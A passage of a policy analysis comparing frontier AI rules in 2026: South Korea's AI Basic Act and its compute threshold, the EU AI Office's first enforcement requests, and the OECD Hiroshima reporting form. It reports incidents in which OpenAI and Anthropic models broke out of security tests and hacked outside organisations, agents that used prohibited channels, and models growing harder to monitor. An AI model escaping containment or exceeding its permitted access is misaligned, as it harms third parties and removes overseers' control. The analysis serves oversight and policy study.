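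Most of Kwak's critics are unnamed, so their views can't be attributed to Naver, LG, SK Telecom or Upstage, the Korean developers with the most advanced models. None of the four needs a representative, because they are Korean companies, and the safety duty probably doesn't apply to their models either. Bae told parliament that the models in the government's programme for independent Korean AI have between 300 billion and 1 trillion parameters (learned numbers).

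A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. A model with 1 trillion parameters would therefore need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP:

6 × 10^12 parameters × 1.7 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 10^26 FLOP

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces compute proportionally. A model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would need about 170 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use.

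The planned national frontier model, however, could fall under the safety duty. Bae said it would have between 2 trillion and about 10 trillion parameters. At the upper end, it would cross the compute threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, even if it used only a tenth of its parameters at a time. The opposition legislator Park Jeong-ha said in a question that the company building it would have capital of 16 trillion won, about 5 trillion of it from the state. The ministry could then be supervising the safety of a model it had helped pay for, and could no longer treat the safety duty as a problem only for foreign companies.

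### Bills that would tighten the frontier rules

The decree changed in July 2026, but the amendments described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) cover matters such as public procurement and access to AI for disadvantaged groups. Proposals to strengthen the frontier rules have come from individual legislators. Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to An Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). Some would loosen the Act, for instance by ending the labelling duty for minor edits such as colour correction.

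Two proposals would affect frontier developers directly. On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argued that powerful new models had made such threats real and that the present law had no adequate system to deal with them. On 25 June, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues proposed requiring operators to define in advance what an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, may do. Operators would also have to manage the risks of connecting agents to outside systems.

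Kim Sung-won's bill would change the Korean regime more than any other. It would let the ministry designate a model because of the danger it posed, so the dispute over whether any model had reached 10^26 FLOP would matter much less. The bill would also address CCIA's objection that the threshold misses efficient models, since the state could designate a Chinese model as readily as an American one. American companies might not welcome the change, because designation on security grounds would depend on who held the power and would be less predictable than a numerical threshold.

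In August all nine bills were still at an early stage in the legislature. The parties have reasons to agree on frontier safety, since the two bills came from opposite sides, but those bills compete with many others on AI for legislators' attention. OhmyNews's *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* reported that members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI by 19 October. Only 15 were mainly about making AI safe and trustworthy, compared with 157 about developing AI or spreading its use.

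On 6 November the government adopted a framework for sorting these proposals. It prefers to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws rather than pass new ones, except in defence and national security, where it wants separate legislation. That could split Kim Sung-won's bill, which covers both security and public safety. The government also promises to act immediately where a risk to life, physical safety or basic rights is confirmed and the law has a clear gap. A new task force on superintelligence has until June 2027 to identify ten priorities for strengthening the national AI plan.

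The Korean government therefore seems in no hurry to burden frontier developers. In September, while leading AI companies abroad were debating whether to slow down, Bae said Korea was in no position to do so, according to Seoul Shinmun. He spoke of taking responsibility for speed instead of controlling it.

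## From signatures to enforcement in the EU, August 2025 to December 2026

In 2026 the EU gained the power to impose large fines on developers, while the Korean ministry held off on imposing its small ones. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent formal questions to more than 30 companies before the end of the month. In November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories of the Code. By early December no proceeding or fine had become public.

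### Eight small signatories leave the list

The European Commission's first list, of 1 August 2025, had 26 full signatories. The list had 28 in April 2026, 21 on 1 August 2026 and the same 21 on 9 September. Between the April and August 2026 lists, Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing disappeared, and AI Studio Delta joined. xAI's separate entry didn't change.

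The Commission gives no reason for the departures. The companies may have withdrawn, or asked the Commission to stop naming them. Or the Commission may have removed companies that don't provide a general-purpose model, because the Code helps with duties under Articles 53 and 55 that those companies don't have. The names disappeared in the last months before fines became possible, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

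None of the eight was a frontier developer, so their departure made little difference to the supervision of dangerous models. More significantly, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere all stayed, though each could have left in July 2026. They may have found the Code tolerable, or expected that leaving just before enforcement would attract the AI Office's attention.

### What signatories did in the year before enforcement

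The Signatory Taskforce, the AI Office's forum for applying the Code consistently, first met on 30 January 2026. According to the European Commission, the Taskforce's Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and list of members. Membership gives a company regular contact with its regulator, but doesn't show whether the company follows the Code.

The best evidence of that is confidential. According to the European Commission's guidance for providers, signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure platform. All providers use the same platform to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models and to report serious incidents. The Commission is not known to have published how many reports it has received, which companies sent them or how often they were late.

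Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. This was OpenAI's own account, and no independent audit is known to have confirmed it.

Published safety frameworks don't distinguish signatories from non-signatories either, since Meta, which didn't sign, has one too. The full signatories and xAI also promised to send the AI Office unredacted copies, but outsiders can't check whether they have.

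In a dispute over access to models in May 2026, two full signatories behaved differently. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being asked, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the talks had not reached the stage where he could speculate about access. He avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for access. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

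Neither company broke the Code by withholding its model from the Commission. Signatories commit to giving independent evaluators access, and the Commission could not demand a model for its own tests until August. Before then, the Commission depended on a company's goodwill to examine its model, even if the company had signed.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to cover this gap by relying on "qualified alerts" about dangerous models from a panel of independent scientists. The panel now has 60 members, according to the European Commission. Agence Europe reported that the AI Office had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The office therefore had limited capacity to scrutinise long technical reports from several of the world's largest companies.

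### Training-data summaries, which anyone can read

Every provider must publish a training-data summary, so the summaries offer a rare chance to compare signatories with non-signatories. The most detailed assessment is *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by AIAL, an Irish research group.

By 7 August 2026, AIAL had found 39 of the summaries and graded 38 of them against the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory note. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. AIAL thought another 20 models should have had a summary but didn't. That count excludes older models, which have until 2027 to comply.

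The summaries were vague in similar ways. Many companies said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The Commission asks in its template which websites a company has crawled, but AIAL found no company that named specific sites, so publishers can't tell from a summary whether a company collected their pages. AIAL also found no mention of any data source involved in current lawsuits over AI training.

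| Developer | Position on the Code | AIAL's remarks on its summaries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full signatory | Kept on a general help page about the Act; one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google | Full signatory | One document for a broad family of models, despite significant differences between them |
| Anthropic | Full signatory | Separate summaries for models in the same family, but unclear dates for data collection |
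| Microsoft | Full signatory | Says only that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content |
| Mistral | Full signatory | Separate summaries for models in the same family, but doesn't identify its web crawlers |
| xAI | Partial signatory | Doesn't mention removing child sexual abuse material from Grok's training data |
| Chinese developers | No record | Only MiniMax had published one that AIAL could find |

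AIAL doesn't discuss Meta, Amazon or Cohere individually, and its overview doesn't break down grades by company, so it can't show whether signatories do better or worse on average. But the individual cases suggest that signing made little difference. xAI rejected the transparency and copyright chapters and still published a summary for Grok, while OpenAI signed the full code and had no summary for one of its leading models.

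AIAL accepts that one summary could cover both of OpenAI's models, Luna and Sol, if Luna is the base model for Sol and the two don't differ significantly. In future it intends to treat such cases as separate models, because it considers both advanced enough to pose systemic risk. AIAL grades strictly, and the AI Office might accept a summary that AIAL gave a D. The grades measure how well companies meet a duty in the Act, not their work on the Code's safety chapter.

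AIAL found no summary from six Chinese companies that had recently released models: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei. Releasing a model's weights doesn't remove the duty to publish a summary, as Arab48 notes. A missing summary is a breach only if the company has put a model on the EU market and can't use the longer deadline, but at least one of the six probably meets both conditions.

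### New powers and two incidents

Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told legislators that complying with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory.

According to Mondaq, the AI Office can now escalate enforcement in steps. It can request information under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts. It can then require the company to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. The Commission can also open proceedings that may end in a fine. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out how the Commission opens and closes these proceedings. The Commission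 can continue investigating after it opens them.

Two incidents gave the AI Office an immediate reason to use these powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to Euronext, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public, and that the Commission might follow up more formally.

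Companies could also expect complaints from others. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office set up a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

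### The August requests for information

The AI Office's first formal requests covered two subjects, one of which was safety and security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), developers had to explain how they protected their models and the buildings and hardware that hold them, including from theft by people or other AI systems. They also had to explain what access they gave outside evaluators, whether they acted on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release.

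Mondaq reports that the other requests were for detailed summaries of companies' training data and an account of how they complied with EU copyright law. These requests went to more than 30 companies that had published no such summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Accounts differ on what the figure of "more than 30" covers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman used it for requests on safety, security and training together. Mondaq and Nemko Digital apply it only to the requests about copyright and training data, which would leave the number of safety requests unknown. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which suggests a common questionnaire with an extra part for the most advanced developers.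 The Commission has not published the letters, so the exact arrangement is unclear.

Mätzler says the AI Office sent the requests on 24 August, whereas Mondaq gives 29 August. The first requests can't date from 29 August, because Borak reported the Commission spokesman's confirmation of them on 26 August. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission's statements don't establish 24 August, which rests on Mätzler's account.

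According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead recipients, because the Act's rules on certain AI systems distinguish simple requests, which a company does not have to answer, from requests by decision. Mondaq explains that this distinction belongs to Article 75, which covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly.

For models, by contrast, the European Commission's *Article 91* provides for only one kind of request. The provider "shall supply the information requested", so a company that received one had to answer it, even though it is called a request. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The power covers questions to model providers about their duties under Articles 53 and 55.

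The maximum fine for failing to answer the AI Office, or for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, is the same as for breaching the safety duties, according to the text of *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* on ai-act-law.eu. A company that ignored the Office to hide a more serious breach could therefore be fined as much for not answering as for the breach.

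### Who received questions, and whether signing mattered

The Commission has officially named only OpenAI and Anthropic, and only for the further questions it sent in November. The other names come from journalists or from inference.

| Questions | What the Commission has confirmed | What only others have reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | It sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, including developers of the most advanced models | Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48 |
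| Before 14 October 2026 | It had asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models | OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to Euronews |
| 6 November 2026 | It sent further questions about incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic | – |

Virkkunen's descriptions of the August requests don't quite match. In an interview summarised by Nemko Digital, she said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had already held close dialogue with some of them. In November she told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had written to all the main AI companies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. If the later statement is accurate, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI very probably received questions too, but "main companies" is a vague term that doesn't identify any of them.

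Neither statement suggests that the AI Office chose recipients by whether they had signed the Code. It reportedly considered whether a company had already talked to it and whether the company had published a training-data summary, and a company could meet or fail both criteria regardless of signing. Signing may still have helped indirectly, because taskforce members meet the AI Office regularly and are more likely to have answered its questions informally.

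The requests also suggest a common standard for providers. As Mätzler reads them, the AI Office expects a provider to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

In November, Virkkunen went further and described using external experts to test a very capable model as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 doesn't mention external experts, and a commissioner's remark to journalists doesn't change the law. But if the AI Office applies her interpretation, companies that refused the Code will still face one of its most demanding measures.

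The non-signatories have said almost nothing in public. According to Nemko Digital, the news service Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had responded when it published its report. Meta was thus as silent as the signatories. No public comment from xAI or a Chinese developer is known.

Virkkunen said on 9 November that the Commission had received replies from all the companies and was analysing them, according to Diário de Notícias. If so, any Chinese recipients also replied, including companies that had not previously taken part in talks. That would be the clearest known change in behaviour since enforcement began, although some replies may be incomplete. The Commission hasn't said how good the replies were or how many of the companies have since published the missing summaries.

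### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission took a harder tone in September as it learned more about OpenAI's agents, which had used websites and communication channels that internal rules prohibited. A spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, which would make it less dependent on what the companies report. It was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this.

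On 9 October it convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that helps to improve itself. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. "Investigating" is too strong if it suggests a formal proceeding. ECO reported that on 9 November Virkkunen still described an investigation as a possible later step and said requests for information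 always came first.

The Act may not apply to these cases. Its duties concern models that a company puts on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. On their view, a model could escape from a laboratory test before its release and do great damage without its developer falling under Article 55. According to Arab48, Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

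The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that a company has never released and much weaker for one already on sale in the EU, because the developer of a model on sale has continuing duties to reduce its risks and secure it against misuse. The Commission later asked which models caused the incidents, and the answer could therefore matter a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a Code that requires risk assessment before release, but their signatures can't extend the Act to activities it excludes.

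On 6 November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards, Diário de Notícias reported. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a report summarised by Uuk. That question is broader than the two summer incidents, because a company that can't monitor its model will struggle to detect later incidents.

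Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. ECO reported that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the officials who said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before disclosing incidents publicly, because those officials were referring only to the first incidents.

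The Code's reporting deadlines have a weakness. They run from when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report long after the incident and still meet the deadline. The public record doesn't show when OpenAI or Anthropic learned of each incident or when they filed their reports, so outsiders can't tell whether either company kept to the Code.

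Virkkunen also thought competition was pushing companies to release products without enough testing. She said some of the industry's warnings about its own models could be marketing, but that a company that called its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The AI Office has not publicly ordered a company to withhold or withdraw a model on those grounds.

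### The position in December 2026

By early December, the Commission had not announced any findings from its review of the replies, a formal model evaluation, an order to correct a problem, or a proceeding that could lead to a fine. Work may be under way in private, since the AI Office doesn't have to publicise every step. Three months is also a short time to analyse technical answers from more than 30 companies, particularly for an office with 40 people working on safety.

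The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to move faster and fully enforce the Act and the Code, in an open letter summarised by Uuk. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also asked it to develop ways to check companies' claims about training compute and test results, because the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

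That criticism applies to signatories as much as to Meta. A signatory's model report follows a known format and contains more detail than an ordinary public statement, but the company still writes it. The Commission's planned test environments would help the AI Office check claims about what a model can do. They would be less useful for checking how much compute a company used or whether its staff followed the safety framework. The AI Office would need internal records for that.

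On 2 December the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta new requests about apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It acted under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms that it is also using to formally investigate X over images made with Grok. Those cases concern the spread of illegal content on app stores, search engines and social media, so they are not evidence that the Commission has treated Meta or xAI more harshly for declining to sign the whole Code.

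## The second round of Hiroshima reports, 2026

In 2026 the OECD replaced its Hiroshima questionnaire with one that smaller firms and users of AI could answer more easily. By 30 November it had published 35 new reports, compared with 25 in the whole of 2025. The number from the nine main frontier developers stayed at five, counting one that is probably Google's, as Cohere joined and Amazon dropped out.

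### A form for more kinds of company

In March the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page invited organisations to try a new version. Participants from seven countries did so, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May and wanted it to reach "beyond large model developers" to firms that build products on other companies' models and to deployers, which put AI systems into use.

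The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, down from 39, in the same seven sections. Those 31 questions have more than 40 lettered follow-ups, so the questionnaire is shorter only by the numbered count. It saves time through its format, which relies heavily on tick boxes. In the first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, companies wrote nearly every answer themselves, and only one question called for a plain yes or no. Version 2.0 also marks which kinds of organisation each question is meant for, so a company that only uses AI can answer "not applicable" when asked about training data.

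Some of the new questions are harder for frontier developers. One asks who decides whether to release a model, what evidence they need, who must approve the release and which safeguards must be in place. Another asks how the company sets the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, although a company without formal thresholds can describe its decision criteria instead. A third asks what controls the company applies to AI agents. But no question requires a test result or a numerical limit on risk.

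Other changes let companies say less. The new form replaces the open question about outside experts with a box for "independent third-party red teaming", in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a yes-or-no question about national AI safety institutes. OpenAI, which named METR and Apollo in 2025, could now just tick the box. Google, which previously mentioned a government tester without naming it, would have to be slightly clearer. Companies also no longer have to state how often they review their security and can instead tick a box to confirm that they do so regularly.

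The copyright options are generous to developers. One safeguard a company can tick is training that makes "non-consumptive use of any underlying data", which is closer to a legal argument for training on protected works than to a measure that protects anyone's rights.

The form also has an optional question where companies can estimate the staff time and annual cost of their compliance work. The answers would be useful evidence in the debate about regulatory burdens, which has so far included very few figures.

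### Who filed in 2026

A copy of the OECD's list saved on 30 November has 31 reports dated 2 October and four from November. Of the 31, 16 give the second quarter as their reporting period and 15 give the third, so the OECD evidently published several months of submissions at once.

Google's second-round report is still unconfirmed. In the stored list, one American entry dated 2 October has no name, and neither does the entry dated 18 April 2025, the date of Google's first report. The list of companies that promised to use version 2.0 also has a gap between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would appear alphabetically. The same company is very probably missing in all three places.

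| Developer | On the May 2026 pledge list | Reporting period | Published | Grade for the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Q3 2026 | 2 October | Accepted in full |
| Microsoft | Yes | Q3 2026 | 2 October | Accepted in full |
| Cohere | Yes | Q3 2026 | 2 October | Accepted in full |
| Anthropic | No | Q2 2026 | 2 October | Accepted in full |
| Google | Probably | Q2 2026, if the entry is Google's | 2 October, if the entry is Google's | Accepted in full, subject to confirmation |
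| Amazon | Yes | – | None | No record |
| Mistral | Yes | – | None | No record |
| Meta, xAI | No | – | None | No record |
| Large Korean developers | No | – | None | No record |
| Chinese developers | No | – | None | Not eligible |

Pledges did not reliably predict who would file in 2026. In a June 2026 guide for participants, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had promised to use version 2.0. Only about 20 of them had a report on the list six months later, whereas all 13 companies that pledged in 2025 filed that year. Mistral had promised a report but hadn't filed one, while Anthropic filed without appearing on the pledge list.

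Of the 13 companies from the 2025 round, Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks have no report for 2026, although all three pledged again in May. They may be late. The OECD accepts reports at any time and set 1 September only as the cut-off for its next review. Amazon was also late in the first round.

By 30 November, all three had nevertheless missed the yearly deadline, SoftBank and Preferred Networks by more than seven months and Amazon by one. The OECD's rules allowed it to remove them from its list of participants. That would be hard to justify when it had tolerated delays by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose second reports came out more than 17 months after their first. The OECD was also partly responsible for the delays, because it had announced in March that a new form was coming.

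Cohere is the only newcomer among the nine main developers, so the longer list is not evidence of wider uptake among frontier developers. Sixteen of the 35 reports came from organisations that had filed in 2025, again counting Google, and 19 came from newcomers. The other newcomers include the Paris transport operator RATP, the advertising company Criteo and the freelance marketplace Malt. Frontier developers' share of the reports fell from a fifth in 2025 to a seventh in 2026.

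Ten of the newcomers are French, and no French organisation had filed in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the launch took place in Paris, so local promotion may have attracted them as much as the simpler form did. South Korea's two reports came from Fayston Preparatory School, which had also filed in 2025, and a company called By My Side Labs.

Neither Meta nor xAI has filed a report in either year. The workload is probably not the reason, since Data Privacy and AI, a very small German consultancy, has reported twice.

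### What the new questions change for OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025, OpenAI answered at length, while Anthropic mostly referred readers to its Transparency Hub. On the new form, both companies are asked for the same facts in the same format.

| Subject | OpenAI's answer in 2025 | Anthropic's answer in 2025 | What the OECD asks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security during tests | Environments that meet "high security standards", with restricted access, logging and monitoring | Reference to the hub | Which of 15 measures the company uses, including network isolation and limits on outbound internet access |
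| Decision to release a model | Senior leaders review safety evaluations and advise management; a board committee oversees risk decisions | Its legal status as a public benefit corporation; reference to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Who decides, on what evidence and with whose approval |
| Records of incidents | Investigation logs, root-cause reviews and lessons for internal teams | Reference to the hub | Whether the company keeps records and how it uses them |
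| Sharing information about incidents | Direct contact with those affected, legal disclosures, and public posts on incidents "with broader impact" | Reference to the hub; an agreement to share threat information with other developers | Which groups have access to reporting channels, and what type of information the company shares |
| AI agents | Real-time monitoring to "track and enforce safe behavior" | No question on the subject | Which controls the company applies, such as limits on what an agent may do |

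The form encourages Anthropic to give more specific answers. A tick next to "network isolation" is a definite claim that an outsider could later check against events, and Anthropic can't substitute a link for it. Anthropic can still put links in the text fields, and companies can answer the question about test security with a general description instead of ticking boxes.

The same form could make OpenAI's reporting less specific. In its 2025 answer on copyright, OpenAI explained that it removed duplicate passages from training data to make a model less likely to memorise them. The new form has no box specifically for that practice, so OpenAI would leave it out if it only ticked boxes.

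The hub has changed since Anthropic's first report. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page described its framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that had not been enacted when Anthropic filed in 2025.

### The July incidents as a test of candour

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and the breaches of three other organisations. A public report on how a company secures its tests would be a natural place to discuss these incidents, but it is unconfirmed whether either company's 2026 report mentions them.

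Both companies could answer every question on the form truthfully without mentioning what happened in July, and the OECD would accept their reports as complete. The OECD asks which security measures a company uses in testing, but not whether any of them has failed. Its questions about responding to incidents focus on systems already in use, which gives a company a reason to leave out a failure during a test. It also asks whether the company documents the steps it takes after an incident, but not what happened or what the steps were.

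The test is fairer to OpenAI than to Anthropic because of their reporting periods. In 2025 the listed period matched the quarter of publication for 24 of the 25 reports, so it probably shows when an organisation filed. If so, Anthropic submitted its report by the end of June, before either disclosure, and the report's failure to mention them would prove little. Anthropic could have sent the OECD a new version before publication in October, but it was not obliged to.

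OpenAI's report belongs to the third quarter, which began in July. Unless OpenAI filed in the first weeks of that month, it knew about the attack when it submitted its answers. Its 2025 report said that certain tests need a controlled environment "to avoid leakage or unintended exposure". The attack, 15 months later, doesn't show that this was untrue when OpenAI wrote it. But if OpenAI gave a similar assurance in 2026 without adding that its agents had since escaped from a test, it would give readers a false impression of how well its controls worked.

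OpenAI could answer candidly and briefly by ticking the box for network isolation, stating that the isolation failed in July and describing what it changed afterwards. It could also state how quickly it noticed the attack, since readers can't judge its claim about monitoring agents in real time without knowing that.

Confidentiality would be a weak excuse for leaving the incidents out, because both companies had already made the basic facts public. The OECD tells organisations not to include confidential or sensitive information, which could cover technical details that might help other attackers.

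The OECD's rules allow it to request a further submission between yearly reports, or supporting information that it doesn't publish. Anthropic's report would be the obvious one to follow up on if the company filed it before the disclosures. Unlike the AI Office, the OECD isn't known to have asked either company about the incidents.

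## What acceptance can and cannot show about a regime's effect

By December 2026, seven of the nine main developers had signed the whole EU Code, five had probably filed in the second Hiroshima round, and only Anthropic was known to have completed its notice in South Korea. These counts measure commitment, but not how much a regime changes what a developer would have done anyway.

The table gives the latest known grades. The EU column is based on the European Commission's list of 9 September, the Hiroshima columns on the OECD's list of 30 November, and the Korean column on Lee Na-yeon's report of 7 August.

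| Developer | EU Code | Hiroshima, 2025 | Hiroshima, 2026 | South Korea, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full | Full | Full | No record |
| Anthropic | Full | Full | Full | Full, if it owed no safety results |
| Google | Full | Full | Full, subject to confirmation | Part |
| Microsoft | Full | Full | Full | No record |
| Amazon | Full | Full | No record | No record |
| Mistral | Full | No record | No record | No record |
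| Cohere | Full | No record | Full | No record |
| xAI | Part | No record | No record | No record |
| Meta | Refused | No record | No record | No record |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu | No record | Not eligible | Not eligible | No record |
| Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | No record | No record | No record | Not covered |

Only one of the 44 entries is a refusal, while 20 are "no record", so most apparent resistance is a lack of any record. Acceptance also doesn't rise with legal force. More of the nine developers accepted Hiroshima reporting, which has no penalties, than the Korean Act, which is binding. Part of that gap exists because the OECD publishes every report, while the Korean ministry doesn't publish every notice.

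### Two opposite readings of the same signatures

Seven of the nine companies signed the Code in full, which has at least two possible explanations. They may have signed reluctantly to avoid trouble with the AI Office, in which case they would change their conduct to keep their promises. Or the Code may require almost nothing new, so that signing is an easy way to look responsible.

Both readings predict a high rate of signing, so a high rate doesn't show which is correct. If an observer in June 2025 thought the two equally likely, and gave at least seven signatures an 80% chance under each, seeing the seven signatures should not change that view.

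"Nothing new" can also mean either that the Code adds nothing to the law or that it adds nothing to a company's existing practice. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* quotes the official position in the first sense, that the Code helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones". A Code that added nothing to the Act could still require a lot of work from a company that wasn't yet complying with the Act. That work would be due to the Act, which would require it of Meta as much as of OpenAI.

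The Code's effect probably also varies by measure. It added more to what companies must tell a regulator than to how they decide on a release, and a count of signatures can't separate the two effects.

Fines became possible when enforcement began in August 2026, but Meta still didn't sign and none of the seven signatories left. This is weak evidence about whether the threat of fines affects acceptance, because the threat grew for signatories and non-signatories alike and so may have barely changed the incentive to sign.

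### The developer's choice as a comparison of costs

A company that cares only about cost should sign if:

new work + legal exposure from signing < (expected fines if it refuses − expected fines if it signs) + extra scrutiny + lost trust

New work means work beyond what the company would have done anyway to comply with the Act. Legal exposure is the risk that someone, such as a rights holder in a copyright dispute, later holds the company to a public promise. An expected fine is the probability of a fine multiplied by its likely size.

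Meta is a useful example because it refused to sign the EU Code. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025, so the maximum EU fine of 3% would be about $6.03 billion, which is 11 days of revenue or about 7% of the year's operating profit. The maximum Korean fine of 30 million won was worth about $22,800 in December 2026, at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *Finance ministry sets $29.6 bil. budget for 2027, up 13.5%* (2026). That is less than four seconds of Meta's revenue, and the EU maximum is about 265,000 times as large.

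A $6 billion fine would be for breaching the Act, not for refusing the Code, and a signatory that committed the same breach would face the same 3% limit. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* also requires fines to be proportionate. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer that refuses to sign faces a higher expected fine, more scrutiny and a loss of trust. Suppose a realistic fine for Meta is a tenth of the maximum, or $603 million, and its chance of being fined in a given year is 2% if it refuses and 1% if it signs. Refusing then adds about $6 million a year to its expected fine. These probabilities are invented, since the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

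Expected fine if it refuses: 2% × $603 million ≈ $12 million

Expected fine if it signs: 1% × $603 million ≈ $6 million

On these figures, refusing to sign costs Meta about $6 million a year in expected fines, a thousandth of the headline number. If signing also reduced any fine by a fifth, the cost of refusing would be about $7 million. If refusal instead raised the chance of a fine to 10%, the cost would still be only about $54 million.

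The gap could also be negative. A signatory gives the AI Office detailed reports on each systemic-risk model, and those reports might reveal a breach that a non-signatory's less detailed file would not. The European Commission may send non-signatories extra requests for information, which would reduce this advantage of not signing.

The trust a company would lose by not signing probably varies more between companies than the fines do. Microsoft and Amazon sell AI to businesses that have their own compliance departments, and a missing signature could come up in every large contract. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so fewer of its customers would ask whether it had signed.

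In Korea, a company has little to lose by either naming a representative or failing to. Filing takes little more than a letter. According to Lee Su-kyung, a company with no representative would owe 20 million won (about $15,200) once the grace period ends. With so little at stake, an overworked legal department or an upcoming office opening can determine whether a company files.

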